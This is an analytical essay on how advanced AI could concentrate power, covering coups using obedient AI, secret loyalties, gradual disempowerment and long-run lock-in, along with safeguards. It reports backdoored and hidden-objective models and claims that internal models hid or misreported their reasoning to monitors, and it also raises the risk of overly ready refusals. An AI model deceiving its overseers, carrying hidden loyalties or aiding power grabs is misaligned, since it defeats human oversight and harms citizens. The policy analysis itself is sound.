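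Rapid progress in AI could make the useful middle period very short. MacAskill asks readers to imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that he and the others would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now.

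### Objections to steering

Attack and defence often depend on the same science. A laboratory that learns how a virus evades the immune system may help both vaccine makers and terrorists. In AI, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into the competition to develop AI. Under Bostrom's original proposal, advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral unless a responsible country makes them. Most countries consider themselves responsible, so this exception is not very reassuring.

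The objection is a good reason to be selective about which technologies to advance. It has much less force against air filters, which are of little use to someone planning an attack. Differential development is therefore more promising for technologies with one direct use than for general-purpose ones, whose effects are harder to predict.

Another objection is that slowing down lets less careful developers take the lead. Buterin argues that, without totalitarian enforcement, whoever cheats most gets ahead. Maas reports the same worry about AI in his Verfassungsblog essay, although he thinks people exaggerate it. The problem is more serious when the careful developer's lead is small. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on safety and still be first, but a company level with its rivals has no such margin. Funding defences avoids the problem because nobody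 has to slow down.

Delaying a technology can also kill people. If a medical technology would save a million people a year, a five-year delay would lead to five million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 1,600. But nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of extinction, whereas the deaths from delay are fairly predictable. Bostrom himself rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would be an existential catastrophe too.

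The most troubling objection to steering technology is that it requires authority that people could abuse. In 2002 Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, because it makes regulation easier to enforce. He also argued that, in an extreme case, a powerful country might have to use force against one that refused to control a technology that could destroy the world. Buterin replies that central authorities are often a source of risk. He points out that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic (scientists still dispute this) and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. He also expects any safety law to exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

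His own soft pause is still partly open to this objection. No single body could use it against one company, but because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the three could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, then demand something in return. Liability and air filters give much less power to anyone, but they also can't stop a determined government. How to weigh these worries depends on whether a reckless developer or an abusive regulator is the greater danger, which probably varies by technology.

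### Who should choose the direction

Everyone in this debate so far has assumed that somebody can identify the protective technologies. Andy Stirling and Adrian Smith, who study technology policy at the University of Sussex, think choosing them is a political decision in which the public should take part. The university's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises their argument that powerful interests find determinism convenient, because people who believe that technology has only one possible future are less likely to ask who chose it.

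In *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*, Stirling (2024) compares innovation to a vector, a quantity with a direction as well as a size. Policymakers usually ask how much innovation there is, how fast it is going and how risky it is. He wants them to ask "which way?, who says? and why?" as well. He complains that official "roadmaps" for technology nearly always show only one possible path. Research on farming, for example, puts more effort into genetics than into ecological methods, and medical research favours cures over prevention.

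*Which Way?* (Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre, 2018) makes a similar point about choosing between research paths, a choice governments typically leave to experts. It cites Danish wind power, among other histories. In the 1980s West Germany built an enormous experimental turbine called Growian, which ran for only a few hundred hours before its owners abandoned it. Meanwhile, Danish craftsmen, local cooperatives and small firms improved much smaller turbines with some state help, and Denmark became a world leader in the industry. In this case a wider group found a better path than the experts had.

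The case for participation is strong where people disagree about values. Engineers can measure how well a filter works, but they have no special authority on how much privacy people should give up for safety. Sandberg accepts that people disagree deeply about whether technologies such as encryption and human enhancement do more good than harm.

Democratic choice has limits, though. People living a thousand years from now can't vote today, and voters in one country can't choose for its rivals. Stirling also wants societies to explore many directions at once. This is sensible when mistakes stay local, as with Danish turbines, where one could fail without affecting the others. It is much less sensible for engineered viruses, because each extra group exploring a new direction adds another chance of a global disaster.

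### If determinism is mostly right

If physics and competition determine whether every major technology appears, campaigns for permanent bans will fail, and unusual designs will survive only where they put their users at little disadvantage. It would still be worthwhile to close the gap between a danger and its defence, and to subsidise a substitute when delay would do lasting harm. A temporary pause could also help if people used the time well. Maas recommends keeping restraint as a backup.

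Barnett and his co-authors go further and expect technologies to arrive in roughly the same order whatever people do. That would still leave some room to change the time between them. In the earlier example, having a defence arrive two years after an attack, instead of ten, cut the risk from 18 per cent to 4 per cent without changing the order.

People who are unsure about determinism have another reason to favour such measures. Suppose a permanent ban would be worth 100 units if determinism is false and nothing if it is true, while a better defence would be worth 40 either way. Someone who thinks determinism is 80 per cent likely should value the ban at 20 units and the defence at 40. At 50 per cent, the ban would be worth 50 units and would be the better choice, provided it took no more resources than the defence.

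Preparing institutions makes sense under most forms of determinism, since a society can be ready or unready for a technology it knows is coming. MacAskill suggests building AI tools that help groups make decisions, removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI, and starting early on laws for matters such as property in space. He thinks some of this work must happen before AI begins to transform the world. Countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it, but a country that is already ahead will have much less reason to agree.

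## How advanced AI could put power in few hands

Concentration of power means that a small group gains control over others, and existing checks can no longer limit or reverse that control. Those checks include courts, elections and the need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs many people to do things like collect taxes, keep the power stations running and guard the palace, and any of them might refuse.

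In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them held back, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag the lawmakers out. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had gathered and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Robots that obeyed the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

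Researchers have described four main ways AI could weaken such checks. A small group could seize power, workers could lose their bargaining power, people could gradually lose influence without anybody planning it, or one developer or country could get far ahead of everyone else.

### Seizing power with few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. The process begins when AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, and governments start using them because their rivals do. If those systems obey whoever heads the institution, even when the orders are illegal, that person no longer needs anyone else's consent.

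Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve their own interests while appearing to serve its users. Every institution that bought the model would get the hidden loyalty with it, and the model might pass it on to later models it helped build. A small group with sole access to the most capable systems would have a further advantage, because everyone trying to stop it would have to use weaker ones.

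The threat could also come from abroad. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyberattack might give the attacker control of an automated army, not just disable it.

AI could make a coup easier partly because copies of the same system behave alike. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each of whom is 90 per cent likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 per cent. If they are replaced by 20 copies of an AI system that is 90 per cent likely to obey, the chance is about 90 per cent. This similarity between copies could also prevent a coup if developers had reliably trained the system to refuse.

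The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that governments would put AI in charge of armed force before they had good controls on who could command it. Today's armies consist mostly of people, so a plotter with excellent software would still need many of them to cooperate. Competition between countries could push armies to automate, but they are usually slow to trust new equipment with decisions about using force.

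Secret loyalties are more plausible than they may sound. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But recognising a date is much simpler than serving a plotter's interests in unforeseen situations without being detected by people looking for secret loyalties.

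### When governments and companies stop needing workers

Ordinary people can lose power without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten those in charge by voting, striking or rebelling. So a government that wants more revenue has reason to build schools, and a company that needs skilled staff has reason to pay them well.

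Once AI can do the work more cheaply, the first reason disappears. The introduction to the series predicts that automation will start at the bottom of organisations and move to the top, until even exceptionally talented people can't compete. Income would then go mostly to whoever controlled AI and the things it needs, such as land, energy and chips. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

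AI's potential to concentrate power has been compared to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need a productive population to tax. AI could have a stronger effect, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to pump it.

The comparison also shows where the argument is weakest, because a government with less reason to look after people doesn't always neglect them. Drago and Laine quote work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970 and later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9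 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by whether rulers had reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that this fear will stop protecting people if AI gives governments far better surveillance and loyal automated forces. That is a good reply, but it makes their argument about autocracies depend on much the same automation of force as a coup does.

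Having strong institutions before new wealth arrives can also protect a democracy. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it put the money into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could imitate Norway, because its institutions were unusually good.

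Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little taxable work, yet rich democracies spend around 8 per cent of their national income on public pensions, largely because old people vote and partly because younger workers expect to be old one day. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a tax of 10 per cent would raise as much as the whole country produces today. Helping everyone would take a much smaller share of national income, even if the government had less to gain from it. Drago and Laine worry that a country paying such benefits would fall behind its rivals. Whether it would depends on whether the tax shrinks its economy once or slows its growth every year.

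The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring great abundance and freedom. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely it is, but the mixed record of oil states supports treating it as a serious possibility rather than the expected result.

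### Losing influence although nobody planned it

The loss of bargaining power still leaves some people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers the possibility that hardly anyone is in charge. It begins with the economy, culture and the state, which all serve people reasonably well at present. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't run without people.

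In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies make things people want mostly because people have the money to buy them. If AI did most of the work and made most of the decisions about what to buy and where to invest, a growing part of the economy could serve purposes that had little to do with what anyone wants.

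Culture might change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, which limits how harmful it can be. If AI systems could keep spreading an idea after people had stopped believing it, that limit would disappear.

Kulveit and his co-authors think people would have trouble resisting because each step makes sense by itself. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more dependent on AI. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, because people doing the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers might therefore see little reason to object until they had lost most of their leverage.

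Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would shift the problem to the state. Citizens would rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes, so they would be secure only as long as the state continued to care about them.

The account's weakest assumption is that people won't react strongly enough. Jedlička objects that its feedback loops all run in one direction, with each loss of influence causing another, and that it leaves out conflict and organised opposition. People have often fought changes that threatened their income, and much labour law exists because they did. Kulveit and his co-authors do expect some resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Their efforts long delayed regulation, but smoking in rich countries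 eventually fell sharply, so the example supports both sides.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. Delegating decisions to machines isn't enough, they point out, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the rules. For example, a city that lets software assign school places can take the job back as long as some officials still know how to do it and have the authority to switch the software off.

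Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners themselves would be under pressure to hand more control to AI.

### One developer or country far ahead

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a faster route. AI that can replace researchers speeds up the development of better AI, and then of technology in general. Robots begin building factories that make more robots. In one of their examples, an automated factory can build another in two years, and owners use three quarters of their factories to build more. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

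Rapid growth makes a small lead more valuable. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent a year, the one that is a year ahead stays 3 per cent richer. If growth rises to 100 per cent a year, the same one-year lead makes it twice as rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time *t* is e^(t²), so that its growth rate keeps rising. If the leader is always one unit of time ahead on the same curve, its economy is e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), times the size of its rival's. That is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2.

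Growth can't speed up forever, though. If both countries follow the same curve and it eventually levels off, the follower catches up. To stay ahead, the leader has to use its temporary advantage to prevent that. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could buy up scarce minerals and good sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, put solar farms on the high seas or in space, or shape international rules in its own favour.

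This final step is the most doubtful. After the Second World War, the United States had about half of the world's manufacturing and, until 1949, the only nuclear weapons, but it did not try to rule other countries. However, its stock of bombs was small at first, and another government might have behaved differently. Rivals that saw themselves falling hopelessly behind would also have strong reasons to steal the leader's technology or even start a war. That makes permanent dominance less likely, but trying to achieve it would still be very dangerous.

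Rapid progress now looks more plausible than it did a few years ago. According to Lü (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书* ("Anthropic updates its prospectus"), Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a year of AI-driven progress equal to two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic said it had not found that any existing model had reached this threshold. At that speed, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead did at the earlier pace.

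| Route | Who would gain control | Weakest link | Would several rival developers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | A leader, a faction or company insiders | Governments give AI control of force before they control who commands it | Yes, if the rivals' systems can expose or resist the attempt |
| Lost bargaining power | Owners of AI and of what it needs, and the states that tax them | Voters and institutions fail to secure a share | Not much |
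| Gradual loss of influence | Perhaps nobody | People don't react in time, and then can't reverse the change | No, and competition might make it faster |
| A runaway lead | One company or country | The leader shuts others out before they catch up | Yes |

### Does the technology itself favour concentration?

The cost of developing the best models favours large companies. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lü reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with around $447 billion due before the end of 2030 and nearly $70 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the payments due in those twelve months would use up all of the company's revenue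 for the period.

Very few companies can make promises on that scale. Larger companies can also spread the cost of training a model over more customers. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs $100 from each to recover it, whereas one with 10 million needs $1,000. Running the model costs money for every customer, however large the company is, but size still gives a company a large cost advantage.

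The commitments also give other people some power over Anthropic. About $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners raising money or regulators approving the facilities. Lü also cites market reports that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. A company that depends on others for money, chips and electricity can't ignore them. It would need investors less if its AI earned enough to pay for the company's expansion.

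Companies also keep their best models to themselves, at least for a while. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

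Many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely, and some are debating whether to keep future ones internal permanently. The companies could then sell outsiders particular products without giving them the models. This would be a reasonable response to the danger of misuse, but it would leave a few companies with abilities nobody else had. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Reports of the gap come mostly from anonymous sources, who gave no measurement of it, though the mathematics suggests it is real.

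On the other hand, the leading companies are close to one another in capability, and others copy them quickly. One way they do this is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. This gives a developer some of the benefit of an expensive model without repeating all the work. Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months suggests that no company can keep a released ability to itself for long.

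That estimate compares models that the public can use. If the best internal models were six months ahead of the public ones, open models would really be 10.4 months behind. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, as assumed earlier, the internal models could complete tasks about 3.7 times as long as open models could, rather than 1.74 times. Distillation would also become much harder, because a competitor can't train on the answers of a model it can't use. Much of the current competition therefore depends on companies continuing to release what they build.

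Having the same model doesn't give everyone the same power, either. Somebody with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies. Open-weight models let a university or a small country do things it otherwise couldn't, but they wouldn't let it match a company with enormous data centres.

At present, the technology favours a few leading developers, but it does not clearly favour any one of them. Whether the group gets smaller depends on things people can still influence, such as who gets access to the best models and who owns the chips. Even strong competition would offer little protection against the two slower routes, because it pushes companies to replace workers and hand over decisions to AI.

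### Rules about who gives the orders

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies and governments to prevent any one person from secretly directing powerful systems. A company could require several people to approve sensitive uses, keep records that no executive can erase, and give outsiders the right to inspect those records.

Nuclear weapons provide some evidence of how well such rules work. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, which makes it much harder for one rogue officer to start a war. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Such rules are easiest to impose on subordinates, but the greatest danger of a coup often comes from leaders.

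In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring him back. The board had the formal authority, but the staff had more bargaining power because OpenAI could not do its research without them. If AI had done most of that research, the staff could not have forced the board to give way. Employees would also have less power to stop an executive who was doing something dangerous, so a company's written rules would matter more than they do now.

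### Models that refuse

Another safeguard is to train models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 instructs them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals are meant to replace part of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials have provided in the past. In the example with 20 commanders, one reliably trained system would block the plot.

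There is little public evidence that this training would still work when the plotter controls the model. Whoever runs the training can usually train the refusal out, or keep a separate version without it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a model that refuses in tests might still cooperate in a real coup, or refuse legitimate orders for its own reasons.

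The model would also have to recognise a coup. An order to send troops to a parliament might be meant to protect the lawmakers or to stop them voting, and a model working on one small part of the operation might not have enough information to tell which. A model that refuses too readily could obstruct an elected government in a real emergency. People who want AI to remain under human control also have reason to be wary of letting it decide which humans are entitled to command it.

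### Letting outsiders look

Secrecy makes most plots easier, so several proposals would require companies to reveal what their internal models can do and how they use them. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects some employees who report dangers. The summaries are a start, but they depend heavily on what the companies choose to examine.

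Legal requirements can make AI companies disclose important information. Outsiders know about Anthropic's spending commitments and its warning of faster progress because companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks. But much of what the public knows about the gap between internal and released models comes from employees talking to reporters.

Inspectors may also be able to find hidden goals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model, without access to its training data or internal workings. This is encouraging for thorough inspections, but the experiment had only four teams and didn't involve a loyalty that a capable group had worked hard to conceal.

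For the slower routes, governments could watch how much they still depend on people. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They expect that share would rise if AI companies replaced workers as the main source of income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. These measurements could give people a reason to act while they still had some leverage, though they would not themselves prevent power from concentrating.

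### Sharing oversight between branches of government

A government with powerful AI is most dangerous when one office controls all of the AI. Davidson and his co-authors therefore favour having several bodies oversee it. They also recommend that governments buy systems from more than one developer, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models doesn't affect every system the government uses.

The South Korean case supports the general idea. Parliament voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. But the vote was possible partly because soldiers had held back, so the example doesn't show that a legislature could stop a president whose forces all obeyed him.

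Overseers also need the means to use their powers. Suppose a president's office has AI advisers that can search every law for a loophole overnight, while parliament has a few dozen lawyers. Parliament would keep its formal powers but struggle to use them. Giving legislatures, courts and auditors comparable AI systems would help, provided these bodies could still use them when the president objected. No country has yet tested such an arrangement under serious pressure.

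MacAskill and Moorhouse would apply the same principle internationally, by spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. A government that wanted to misuse AI would then need equipment on other countries' territory. This protection would be weaker if one country could build replacements quickly. Governments would get more protection by arranging it before any of them had a large lead.

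### Spreading access or controlling it

Safeguards against domination can conflict with safeguards against misuse. If many people have the most capable models, no group can easily dominate the others, but more people could use the models for terrorism or crime. If one government or company controls the models, it can keep them away from terrorists, but everyone else has to trust it not to use them to dominate.

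As a simple illustration, suppose that each independent holder of a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, and that the chance of one holder dominating the rest is 20 per cent divided by the number of holders. The table gives the chance that at least one of these two disasters happens, first with a 1 per cent chance of misuse per holder and then with 0.1 per cent.

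| Number of holders | Chance of domination | Chance of either disaster, at 1% misuse per holder | Chance of either disaster, at 0.1% misuse per holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 63.5% | 9.7% |

Three holders are the best of these options when misuse is more likely, and ten are best when it is less likely. The percentages are invented, and real holders would differ greatly in how careful and powerful they were, but neither a monopoly nor unlimited access does well in either version. The best number of holders also depends on how good a society's defences are. If air filters and vaccines made an engineered virus much less dangerous, for example, it would be safer to let more people use models with extensive knowledge of biology.

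Some abilities should also be more widely available than others. A model that helps people challenge a government decision in court gives them some protection against domination without helping anyone make a weapon. Companies can try to separate helpful uses from harmful ones by letting the public use a model while blocking dangerous requests. This preserves much of the benefit, but the company can still cut off anyone it likes, so users are less independent than they would be with their own copy of the model.

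More people can oversee a model without more people being able to operate it. A court, a parliamentary committee and an allied government could all inspect the same system, and its most dangerous uses could require approval from all three, without any of them having a copy to misuse. This is probably the most promising compromise for the most dangerous models. Its main weakness is that the operator might stop cooperating. The overseers would then need an independent way to enforce their decisions, such as control of the chips or the electricity.

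Releasing a model too widely or restricting it too tightly could be hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A government or company can widen access to a restricted model later, but only if the people in control agree, and by then they might have a lot to lose.

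## Whether concentrated power could last

People who gain control of a country may never want to give it up, but past rulers have all eventually died or lost power. Whether that would still be true matters a great deal to longtermists. In Tarsney's model, most of the expected value of changing the future can come from a small chance that the change lasts extremely long. Most of the expected harm from a regime can likewise come from a small chance that it lasts that long.

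Long-run lock-in means that a set of values, rulers or institutions becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. A regime with a constant 5 per cent chance of falling each year survives for 20 years on average. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. For a regime to last that long, AI would have to remove nearly everything that has ended regimes so far, not just make dictators somewhat safer.

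### What has ended regimes

Every ruler so far has died, and between 1000 and 1800 the deaths of European monarchs often led to civil wars and wars between countries, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). Much of the trouble came from uncertainty about who would rule next. People had partly solved this problem centuries before computers. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes research on 27 European monarchies, in which passing the crown to the eldest son was associated with fewer civil wars, fewer coups and longer dynasties.

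Modern dictatorships usually survive a ruler's death too. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that 87 per cent of the regimes were still in place a year later, and 76 per cent after five years. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Part of this gap is probably because the regimes whose leaders died in office were stronger to begin with. Those leaders had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others.

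A successor may still want something different. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him and supervised his education. Franco died in November 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution, with the new king's support.

The main threat to living rulers has come from insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the Cold War, coups have accounted for a smaller share of departures and popular revolts for a larger one.

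Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany in 1945 and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979. Rivals can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) that a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from freer countries or fall dangerously behind them, but that what those leaders see there may make them lose faith in their own system. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

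### How AI might remove each cause

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman then made the argument in much more detail in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In", which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can.

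MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country dominates the world and its leaders want a constitution to last forever. A written constitution means whatever its current readers take it to mean. The leaders could instead train an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. Because a computer can exactly copy the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, later officials could load the original and ask what a clause was supposed to mean. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The leaders' deaths would then matter much less, and nobody would need to choose a successor.

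Stored copies can suffer damage, so the leaders would keep several in different places and compare them. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and the leaders restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, this would happen about once in two billion years.

Value drift is a harder problem. An AGI that governs a changing world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. The proposed safeguard is to have the original, unmodified AGI check the later versions that do the work. But the original might struggle to understand a world thousands of years newer than its training, and the systems that explain that world to it could mislead it.

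The third step is to replace police, soldiers and officials with AI systems and robots. This would remove the people who carry out coups and make a popular revolt close to hopeless. Finally, if the country has no outside rival, nobody can invade it or show its citizens a better way to live.

The table shows why a regime would have to take all of these steps. It assumes, for illustration, that each of six causes has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down the regime each year.

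| Step taken, in addition to those above it | Causes it removes | Yearly chance of falling | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6% | 17 years |
| Exact storage of goals | The ruler's death, succession disputes | 4% | 25 years |
| Copies that check one another | Drifting values | 3% | 33 years |
| Enforcement without human staff | Defection by officials, revolt | 1% | 100 years |
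| No outside rival | Outside enemies | Whatever nobody thought of | Unknown |

Removing five of the six causes gives the regime only about a century. After that, its survival depends on the last cause and any missing from the list.

The argument depends most on the premise that developers can make an AI system keep to a complicated goal in situations they never foresaw. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and the first three steps all depend on it, because exact copying preserves a system's mistakes too. But if developers failed, the result might be a lasting regime run by AI for its own purposes, so the premise matters more to whether a particular ruler gets what they want than to whether power stays concentrated.

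### Lasting effects without a single ruler

MacAskill thinks that choices made this century could have permanent effects even if nobody rules the world. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armies' AI systems to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems. People who stopped ageing could keep their wealth and influence indefinitely. Parents and companies might choose the values of the children and AI systems they create. MacAskill points out that a dictatorship whose citizens were designed to like it would not need to spy on them. Even a democracy might unintentionally preserve its prejudices by choosing its children's values, if moral progress has depended on each generation disagreeing with the last.

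Settling space could make the distribution of power permanent for a different reason. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first can keep it. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. Past advantages in defence have been temporary. Constantinople's land walls kept attackers out for about a thousand years, until the Ottomans brought cannon. MacAskill replies that weapons would stop improving once people had invented nearly everything, but nobody knows whether the final weapons would favour defenders.

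He also describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are fairly sure of staying in power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which would total 10,230 years. If each period lasted only ten years, with the same risk per period, their chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. Their long-term survival therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling, which no regime has kept up for long.

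Longtermists usually hold that the effects of most actions fade over time and that extinction is an exception. MacAskill doubts that it is such an exception. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, there is a one in four chance that space near Earth stays empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it seems, assuming that the replacements would be as good as humanity. These numbers are guesses, but they show that the value of preventing extinction depends partly on how humanity compares with the civilisation that might replace it.

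MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. To act on this, people need to know which permanent effects would be good. He makes a better case that the effects could last than that people could predict their value. A world dictatorship would probably be bad, especially if, as he expects, the people who seize such power are unusually cruel and self-absorbed. It is much less clear whether auctioning star systems would turn out better than distributing them some other way.

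### Reasons it might not last

A permanent regime would be difficult to set up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. If each step had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 0.8 per cent. But the steps are connected, because AI good enough to conquer rivals would also help a regime control its citizens. If the first step had a 30 per cent chance and each of the others then had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of completing all four would be 15 per cent.

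The rulers might also change their minds. Anyone who sets a goal for the next million years is likely to dislike some of the results, so a sensible ruler would leave a way to revise it. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might reconsider or give up power. This is a good reason to doubt that one fixed goal would last forever. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because the ruler could keep the right to revise the goal and never meet anyone who argued for different revisions.

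Complicated systems also fail in ways their designers did not plan for. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a main guidance computer and a backup, both running the same software. The same error shut them down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost. Eleven copies of an AGI could share a flaw in the same way, but the two-billion-year figure assumes that they don't. A defender of the argument can reply that a breakdown ends a regime only if somebody else takes over. With no rival or organised opposition, the system might restart from a backup. That is plausible for a brief failure, but a long one would give people time to organise.

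If several powerful countries survived, they would keep pressuring one another to change. Caplan's argument would then still apply, at least to regimes that need human leaders. Surviving rivals therefore seem to be the best protection against one permanent world regime. They would offer less protection if each had entrenched itself at home and none could successfully attack the others.

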